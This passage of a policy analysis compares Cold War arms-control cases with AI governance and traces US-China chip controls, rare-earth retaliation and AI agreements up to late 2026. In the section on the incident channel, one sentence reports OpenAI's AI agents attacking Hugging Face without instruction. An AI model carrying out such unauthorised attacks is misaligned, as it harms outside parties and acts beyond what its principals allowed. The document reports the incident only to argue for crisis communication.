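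The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Spies had given it a design, which the Chiefs had not allowed for in their estimate.

In the *Memorandum by the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the State–War–Navy Coordinating Committee* (1946), published by the Office of the Historian, the Chiefs argued that the United States should lead the way to international control before other countries had atomic bombs. They reasoned that American cities and industries were unusually good targets and that American preeminence "will wane with the passage of time." But they also wanted "effective controls and safeguards" before the United States disclosed any specialized technology.

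Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, presented the American plan to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. According to Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), an International Atomic Development Authority would track the world's uranium and thorium, own or manage every dangerous plant, and do all research on atomic explosives itself. Countries could run smaller, harmless activities under license. The Authority would punish violations, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch had added the punishments to an earlier American report by a committee under Dean Acheson, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

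This arrangement made inspection easier. An inspector who finds a uranium plant has trouble proving that its owner means to make bombs. But if only the Authority may run such plants, anyone else's plant is a violation whatever its purpose.

The Baruch Plan would have taken effect in stages. Leading senators had insisted on this, according to a record published by the Office of the Historian. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when an adequate system of control was in "effective operation" and the punishments for violations were settled. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes the condition as an assurance that no other state could build a bomb. Baruch also made the offer subject to American constitutional processes, which gave the Senate a say.

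Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, and only then consider how to enforce the ban. Each proposal put the risk on the other country. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and stop its own project while the Americans still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could look for a Soviet one.

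Better terms probably would not have produced an agreement. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses Stalin's papers to show that Soviet leaders took great care over their position at the United Nations, but he notes that this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or desirable. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb, and Gromyko wrote decades later that Stalin would not have given it up. On December 31, 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote had no practical effect because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

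American commitment was uncertain too. A June 1946 State Department memo (Office of the Historian, 1946) warned that the United States itself might not want "unhampered inspection" of its military sites and factories. The Joint Chiefs had pointed out that foreign inspectors in American plants would threaten patents and secret commercial processes. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) draws lessons from the plan for other dangerous technologies. It concludes that radical schemes for international control can attract broad support, but that the support can be thin and cynical.

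Even if the Baruch Plan had been carried out, the United States would have kept an advantage. It would have given up its bombs but not the engineers who built them, so it could have rearmed faster than anyone else if international control had collapsed. The plan was never adopted, and in 1949 the United States had an estimated 235 warheads while the Soviet Union had one.

### Nuclear tests, 1963

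By 1963 the United States had an estimated 29,459 warheads to the Soviet Union's 4,238, a lead of about seven to one. American scientists also thought they understood their weapons better than Soviet scientists understood theirs. A 1958 study led by the physicist Hans Bethe for President Eisenhower found that the United States would be ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of that year. A test ban would therefore preserve an American advantage. The Joint Chiefs disagreed, arguing in April 1963 that only energetic testing "in all environments" could achieve or maintain superiority.

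The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on all nuclear tests since October 1958. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the talks through declassified documents. Scientists from both blocs agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Smaller underground tests were hard to distinguish from earthquakes without inspecting the site.

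The number of inspections became the central dispute. American officials first wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory. They later thought 8 to 10 would be enough, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. The Soviet side offered 3, then none, and then 2 or 3 again. At their closest, the two sides were two or three inspections a year apart, though they also disagreed about how inspectors would work. The LBJ Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), a declassified history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, attributes the failure to ban underground tests to the dispute over verification.

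Part of the American demand for inspections rested on a mistake. In late 1958 the Air Force office that tracked foreign tests concluded that small Soviet earthquakes were much more common than previously estimated, so more inspections would be necessary. The office had greatly overestimated the number of earthquakes. Soviet negotiators correctly challenged the figure, but the office's work was so secret that Americans took years to find the error.

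Khrushchev had a reason to refuse inspectors even if he did not plan to cheat. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." The Soviet Union feared inspection because it was behind and did not want the Americans to know how far, whereas in AI the leader probably has more to lose from inspection.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 5, 1963, avoided the need for inspections by banning nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where other countries could detect them from outside. It allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris left the testing country's territory, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. The treaty did little to limit the American weapons program, since every American test since November 9, 1962, had already been underground, according to the Federation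 of American Scientists. The Joint Chiefs endorsed the treaty only after the White House met their conditions on further testing and better monitoring, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

Kennedy wanted a test ban for two main reasons. Fallout from open-air tests alarmed people around the world, and a study completed in 2001 tentatively linked it to more than 11,000 American cancer deaths. He also feared that the bomb would spread to many more countries, and in March 1963 he said that 15 to 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. China worried him most. He told his negotiator in Moscow, W. Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would consider joint action against the Chinese program, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

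France and China never signed, and both saw the treaty as superpower hypocrisy. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and held 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980. The superpowers kept testing underground, and the United States held about 20 tests a year through the 1970s and 1980s. Debris from both superpowers' tests sometimes crossed borders, as documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, judges that the treaty did little to limit the superpower race but helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. The leading state had therefore accepted a limit that constrained newcomers more than itself.

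### Germ weapons, 1969

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and restrict its research to defenses such as vaccines. He asked for nothing in return. The US Army had worked on these weapons since 1943, and its program was among the most advanced in the world, although American intelligence knew too little about the Soviet program to tell whether, or by how much, the US was ahead. Three months later Nixon extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

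Biological weapons were poorly suited to American purposes. They act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side, and the United States could already answer any attack with nuclear weapons. They were also cheap to make. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that a country with a huge nuclear arsenal gained almost nothing from a weapon that would let small states kill on a similar scale, and that American research would show them how to make it. Gavin's strategies of inhibition follow the same logic, except that here the leading state restrained itself in order to discourage others.

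Politics helped as well. Critics had objected to the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial. Nixon kept the tear gas, the herbicides and a stock of chemical weapons, which were the weapons critics complained about most, though he promised not to use lethal chemical weapons first.

His decision cleared the way for the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. The convention provided for no inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

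The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own program. Nobody could check whether either country was keeping its promise. Biopreparat, which appeared to work on civilian medicine, employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow admitted the truth only in 1992, under Boris Yeltsin. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement that the United States was ending its biological weapons program.

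American security did not depend on germ weapons before or after 1969, so Soviet cheating gave the United States no reason to regret Nixon's decision to give them up. But a promise that nobody could verify did not restrain the main rival. A leading state can safely make such a promise only when it would be content to keep it even if its rivals broke theirs.

### Missiles with several warheads, 1972

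Nixon treated another new weapon, the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (MIRV), very differently. MIRVs are warheads that share a missile but can each hit a separate target. The United States first flight-tested them in August 1968 and began deploying them on Minuteman III missiles in 1970. The Soviet Union did not test a comparable system until 1973, so the American lead was about five years.

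Many Americans saw the danger of a race in MIRVs. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge the president to propose that both countries immediately stop deploying new strategic weapons. That same month the United States offered the Soviet Union a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs if inspectors could visit Soviet missile sites, which Moscow had refused for years. Soviet negotiators offered a ban on production and deployment but not testing. As in 1946, each side proposed a sequence that protected its own position. The American proposal would have stopped the Soviet Union before its first MIRV test, after the United States had finished most of its own. The Soviet proposal would have let Soviet engineers catch up in testing while a production ban, which nobody could check from outside, held the Americans back.

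The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements, known together as SALT I, on May 26, 1972. One restricted missile defenses, and the other froze the number of missile launchers (silos and submarine tubes) for five years. Satellites could count launchers, so neither side needed inspectors. The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 silo-based missiles and the United States with 1,054, but it did not limit the number of warheads. American officials defended having fewer launchers partly by pointing to their roughly two-to-one lead in warheads.

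The Pentagon had justified MIRVs mainly as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses. The first of the two agreements greatly reduced that need, but the United States went on deploying them anyway. By the late 1970s it had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each and 496 Poseidon missiles on submarines with about ten each:

550 × 3 + 496 × 10 = 6,610 warheads on 1,046 launchers.

The Soviet Union then did the same with larger missiles. It had 308 silos for its heaviest, the SS-18, which could carry ten warheads. Those missiles alone could aim 3,080 warheads at the 1,054 American silos, almost three for each. In the late 1970s, American strategists worried that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of their land-based missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had run the negotiations as Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970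 about a world full of MIRVs.

The United States might not have been able to get a ban, since Moscow might have rejected any that kept it from acquiring the technology. But Washington attached a condition that it expected the Soviet Union to refuse, and it did not slow its own tests or deployment to see whether a better offer would work. Satellites could not show what was inside a missile, so a ban was easiest to verify before either side had completed its tests, and that chance had passed by 1972.

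### What five cases can support

| Case | Did the limit freeze an American lead? | Was it verifiable? | Did the United States fear the weapon's spread? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Over Japan, yes; it gave up a possible lead over Britain | Yes, without inspectors | No | Battleship limits held until Japan left |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | In knowledge, but not in bombs | Only with international control of plants | Yes | No agreement; Soviet bomb in 1949 |
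| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Partly; both sides tested underground | Yes, from outside | Yes | Less fallout; the arms race continued |
| Biological weapons, 1969–1972 | No | No | Yes | Large secret Soviet program |
| MIRVs in SALT I, 1972 | No; it left the lead unrestrained | Launchers yes, warheads no | Little | The Soviet Union caught up |

The United States never gave up a weapon that it led in and relied on before controls applied to its rival. It scrapped battleships that Congress was reluctant to pay for, stopped a kind of testing in 1963 that it had already replaced, and abandoned germ weapons because it had better weapons. In 1946 and 1970, when giving up a weapon would have weakened it, it attached conditions that the Soviet Union refused. This fits the prediction that a leading state accepts limits that require it to give up little.

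Fear that a weapon would spread helps to explain the test ban and Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons. But in 1946 Washington feared the spread of the bomb and still would not limit itself first. Verification mattered for compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union kept the test ban and the freeze on missile launchers reasonably well, and each could monitor the other from outside its territory. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, under which nobody could check compliance.

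Five cases can't establish a rule. If each of the table's three conditions were either present or absent, they could combine in eight ways, so at least three combinations have no example. The cases also come from one country, except for Britain, which had the largest fleet in 1921 and accepted equality with a rising power it could no longer afford to outbuild. Nor are the cases independent, since both sides learned from the failure of inspection talks in the 1950s to look for limits they could check by satellite.

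The record looks different if it includes two other treaties, which suggest that a leading state can accept a good deal of foreign inspection. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, Soviet and later Russian inspectors spent 13 years outside a private missile plant in Magna, Utah, checking the vehicles and containers that left it. The treaty did not require the company to show them how it made its missiles. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 opens private American chemical plants to international inspectors, although Congress reserved the president's right to refuse an inspection on grounds of national security.

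### Where AI differs

Governments were the only buyers of battleships and warheads. Congress could end a naval race by refusing to fund it, and Nixon could end a weapons program by ordering the military to stop it. But private companies pay for most AI development, so a lasting limit would need a law that binds them.

Atomic energy also had civilian uses, and the Joint Chiefs warned in 1946 that any country producing it for industry would be "within a short step" of a bomb. But no industry yet depended on it, so an international authority could have taken it over at little economic cost. Applying Baruch's method to AI would be far more disruptive. If only an international authority could run very large training clusters, any other such cluster would be an obvious violation, but companies already own many and use the same chips to serve customers.

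AI leads are also shorter than nuclear leads were. The Soviet Union took about four years to match the first American bomb and about five to follow American MIRV tests with its own, while the best Chinese AI models trail American ones by roughly seven months. The Washington Naval Treaty took under three months to negotiate, but the test ban took nearly five years and SALT I took two and a half. An AI treaty negotiated at the pace of SALT would probably be signed after both countries had the capability it was meant to prevent.

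The United States gave up the chance to ban MIRVs for a lead that lasted only about five years. A short lead might still make a limit easier to accept, because the leading state gives up only a few months of advantage, but leaders who expect AI to give the winner lasting dominance would value even a seven-month lead more highly.

The MIRV case most resembles AI in the difficulty of inspection. Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads inside them, and data centers are similarly hard to inspect from outside. The superpowers responded to the 1972 freeze on launchers by putting more warheads on each missile, and AI developers could respond to a limit on the number of chips by getting more out of each chip.

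AI should be easier to control in one respect than the bomb was in 1946, because few companies can make advanced chips. The Joint Chiefs noted that all the major powers then had some access to the raw materials for a bomb. The scarcity of chipmakers already helps Washington limit its rivals. It would also help with an agreed limit, but only if the United States let someone else count its chips.

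## How has China responded, and which limits have both states accepted?

So far China has responded to American chip controls mainly by trying to do without American chips and by restricting exports of metals that American factories need. It has also proposed international rules for AI and made a few joint promises with the United States about how to use the technology. None of those promises limits how capable a model may become or how much compute a developer may use.

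### Turning down American chips

China condemned the controls from the start. In December 2022, two months after the first chip rule, it filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In May 2023 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced that products from the American memory maker Micron had failed a security review. The regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying them, but neither this nor the WTO complaint changed American policy.

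Beijing's less expected response was to turn down chips that Washington was willing to sell. After the Trump administration agreed in July 2025 to license Nvidia's H20 again, the Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain the chip's alleged security risks, and officials urged Chinese companies to avoid it. Nvidia denied that the chip had any hidden access. According to the Financial Times, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had offended Chinese leaders by talking openly about making Chinese developers dependent on American technology. As a result, Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, when licenses were available again, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April, before the license requirement stopped the trade.

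China found the H200 harder to refuse. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million of them for 2026, far more than Nvidia had in stock. In January, Chinese customs officers told shipping agents that the chip was not permitted. Two weeks later, according to Reuters, Beijing approved the purchase of several hundred thousand. Few purchases seem to have followed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20, 2026, that he saw a "paucity of orders" for the H200 because China was trying to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent was defending the administration's chip policy, but his account fits Nvidia's report in February that it had earned nothing from the H200 in China.

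Huawei's Ascend 910C helps to explain why Beijing treated the two chips differently. It does about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about 800 × 16 = 12,800. That is more than five times the H20's 2,368 and about four-fifths of the H200's 15,832. The difficulty is making enough of them. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the chips in 2026. The H200s that Chinese companies wanted would have supplied about four times as much arithmetic speed:

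(2,000,000 × 15,832) ÷ (600,000 × 12,800) ≈ 4.1

American rules and Nvidia's inventory would have kept deliveries well below two million. Still, by discouraging purchases, Beijing denied its own AI developers computing power so that Chinese chipmakers would have customers. This slows Chinese AI in the short run, although Beijing did it to strengthen the industry later.

The Chinese government has also paid for the effort. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of a national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47.5 billion. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30 percent complete. Chinese commentators widely agree that further American curbs will only speed up self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). But the chip fund dates from 2014, eight years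 before the controls, so the controls strengthened an existing policy.

### Rare earths and the truce

China could do more damage by restricting metal exports. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, and it began to use this position as the United States tightened its chip rules. On December 3, 2024, the day after BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips, optical equipment and ammunition.

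In April 2025, China responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. By May its magnet exports had fallen by about three-quarters from a year earlier, to roughly 1,240 tonnes, and Ford had to halt a factory in Chicago for a week. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again as part of a deal over magnets.

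China took its largest step on October 9, 2025, ten days after BIS issued the affiliates rule. It added five more rare earths to its export control list and claimed authority over trade between other countries. A foreign company would need a Chinese license to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the product's value. The United States had long used a similar method, the Foreign Direct Product Rule, against China. Beijing also planned to review exports for advanced chipmaking case by case, which could have delayed supplies to the factories that make Nvidia's processors. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff, and three weeks later he and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to the truce.

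The two governments described the truce differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) says China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. According to The Telegraph (India)'s *Trump and Xi announce pause on rare earth controls*, China's commerce ministry said only that it would pause the October controls for a year, and the April controls stayed in place.

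Later events support the Chinese version. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the White House said China would address American concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, The Federal reported. There would have been less to address if China had eliminated its controls. China's main account of the summit did not mention rare earths, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

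Trump and Xi have since extended the truce to January 10, 2027. When they met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, China's separate suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony had about a week left. Beijing therefore had an easy way to respond to the American rule on remote access, which took effect that day, by letting the suspension lapse. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

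Retaliation has worked better for China than condemnation. It helped reopen sales of Nvidia's H20 chip and led the US to suspend its affiliates rule, but it has not reopened sales of Nvidia's best chips.

### China's proposals for governing AI

In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China opposed "exclusive groups" and the use of technological monopolies to hold back other countries' AI. On July 26, 2025, three days after Trump's AI Action Plan, China published a more detailed text, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang also used the conference to propose a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai.

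In the 13-point plan, China called on governments to build data centers and networks, share data, support open-source models, and help developing countries use AI. On safety, it proposed that they assess risks, sort AI systems by risk, test them, and share information about threats. It also backed the UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The plan is not binding and sets no ceiling on training.

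Xi promoted the proposed organization at the APEC summit in 2025. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them developing. That summer, the UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue in Geneva, and the G7, a group of rich democracies, invited the heads of leading AI companies to its summit in France. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) treats these meetings as signs that the two powers are moving apart on governance.

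Xi has been more general in person. At the White House on September 24, 2026, he told Trump that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries should jointly prevent its misuse. He also said the right course was to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other," according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The last remark reads as a complaint about export controls.

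China has not asked for the AI rules that would slow the United States, which counts against the reading that it favors rules because it trails. It does trail, and American officials have treated UN bodies as a threat to their advantage. But a cap on training at 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, would be about 17 times the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5. It would therefore bind American developers years before Chinese ones at their present scale, and China's 2025 plan contains nothing like it. China also stayed out of the Seoul statement of May 2024, although the statement's risk thresholds would have affected American models first.

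The other reading is that China has its own reasons. A world organization in Shanghai would give it influence over standards, and support for developing countries wins votes at the UN. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, so governments that adopt open models will often adopt Chinese ones. The Communist Party also worries about technology it cannot control, whoever invented it.

This second reading explains more of the text, but China's position as the follower still matters. Much of what China proposes, including open models, shared data and no exclusive groups, would help it catch up. If Washington accepted the 2023 initiative as written, it would have to give up its chip controls, while American developers could carry on as before. In this sense, China's proposals target American restraint on rivals. The two readings would be easiest to tell apart if China took the lead in AI,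 because it would then have less reason to press for open access.

### What China requires of its own developers

China has regulated its developers more strictly than the United States in one respect. Since August 15, 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Executive Order 14110 contained no such requirement. Regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Under a technical standard from that year, a developer draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger test bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable.

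The test mostly concerns speech. The standard's first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values," which includes calls to overthrow the political system. Other categories cover discrimination, trade secrets and personal rights. The 2023 rules do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. They set no compute threshold and require no plan for catastrophic risks such as those California's SB 53 addresses. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, signed voluntary safety commitments similar to those American companies made to Biden in 2023.

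The Chinese government accepts that regulation may slow its companies down, but it has not shown that it would accept a limit on AI capability. Its rules also have little force outside China, because anyone abroad can remove the safeguards from an open-weight Chinese model.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, after Biden and Xi agreed to them the previous November. The talks produced no joint statement. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials protested American restrictions. The two countries did co-sponsor each other's UN resolutions on AI that year.

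In Peru on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*, a Slovak report, quotes the White House statement and adds that it was unclear whether further talks would follow. The Chinese foreign ministry's account includes the same commitment on nuclear weapons.

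This was mutual restraint, but each government gave up very little. Neither wanted a machine to decide on nuclear war, and Biden had already barred American agencies from automating the deployment of nuclear weapons three weeks earlier. Neither can inspect the other's command system to check compliance.

Official talks on AI resumed only after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. On the flight home, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed AI guardrails and the H200 chip, according to The Next Web. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government explicitly mentioned the technology contest in its published account. In July, China's foreign ministry nevertheless said it was ready to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders'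 AI consensus* (2026).

At the September 2026 summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to continue a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two leaders had agreed on that term, but China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue," as The Express Tribune reported in September 2026.

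On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the talks to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, and that the channel would let each alert the other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

An incident channel could be useful even though it limits neither state. If American AI agents attacked a Chinese bank without instruction, as OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Beijing would have to judge within hours whether it was an accident or an American attack. A call from Washington would help. But the caller would have to admit the failure, and a government could stay silent to protect a company or a secret program. Bessent did not say which incidents count as serious or whether either side must report them.

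Accounts of the November 19 meeting in Shenzhen differ. The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In Washington the next day, Trump said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us." He gave no details of what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A day earlier, he had told the APEC summit that he opposed anything to control AI.

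Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. That covers much more than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but "involved" is a weaker requirement than the "control" specified then. A commander who ordered an attack and then let software choose every target would arguably meet it. Bessent also did not define "major".

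Xi's language was broader and committed him to less. In the foreign ministry's account, which the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone published as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely, prevent AI's security risks and keep AI "always under human control." He does not mention guardrails or military operations in that account. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports an agreement to draw up an action plan, but for the relationship as a whole, not for AI specifically.

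| Date | American account | Chinese account | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | The use of AI in nuclear decisions |
| September 2026 | Incident channel and "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | Incident channel and "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | Nothing |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails"; a human involved in any major military operation | Closer coordination on security risks; AI always under human control | Unclear until a text appears |

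Under Trump, American accounts of what was agreed have repeatedly gone further than Chinese ones, on rare earths in 2025 and on AI in 2026. It is safer to treat only the 2024 statement, the incident channel and the dialogue as agreed, because both governments have announced them. The evidence for the military pledge is Bessent's word and a general Chinese phrase consistent with it. The leaders' next chance to put the guardrails in writing is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they are expected to meet again (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

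### Do the chip controls harm cooperation?

People who think so can point to both words and actions. Chinese officials raised American restrictions at the Geneva talks, and Xi raised them more politely in Washington. The affiliates rule of 2025 set off that year's most dangerous trade dispute, and governments don't negotiate well on AI safety while threatening each other's factories. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the November 2026 rule, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' view that the new curbs could test the limits of the détente.

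If the United States says it wants the largest possible lead, China has reason to suspect that any limit the United States proposes is meant to preserve that lead. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, reads American policy as an attempt to manage risks jointly while keeping the technological advantage. Trump gave him good grounds by saying at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins."

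The timing of events suggests that US export controls have not stopped China from meeting with the United States or accepting limits. China signed the Bletchley Declaration about two weeks after BIS widened its chip controls in October 2023. Xi agreed to the nuclear statement two years after the controls began. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after BIS issued its rule on remote access, and Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis quoted in the Straits Times, called Trump "Xi's best option" for stopping the spiral of export controls. On her account, the controls gave Xi a reason to stay close to Trump.

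Other disputes have done more visible harm to talks than the one over chips. In July 2024 China suspended consultations on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Another obstacle would remain even if the US removed every chip control. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless both governments have agencies that can test models, define thresholds and follow up.

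The timing of the Shenzhen meeting is weaker evidence than it looks, however. China was hosting APEC and had planned the summit long before the rule appeared, so canceling would have hurt Xi more than the rule did. He also gave up nothing at the summit that he wanted to keep. So far, chip controls have not stopped the two governments from making agreements that demand little of either side. It is unclear whether the controls would block a more demanding agreement, such as a cap on training runs, because neither government has publicly offered one to the other.

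On balance, US chip controls probably make a mutual cap on AI harder to reach, since Beijing would want access to the chips restored before it agreed to a freeze that left it in second place. But easing the controls is also one of the few things Washington could offer in return for a cap. So far it has used that leverage to keep magnets and rare earths flowing, by granting relief on the H20 and suspending the affiliates rule. Neither government has reported an exchange of chips for a limit on AI.
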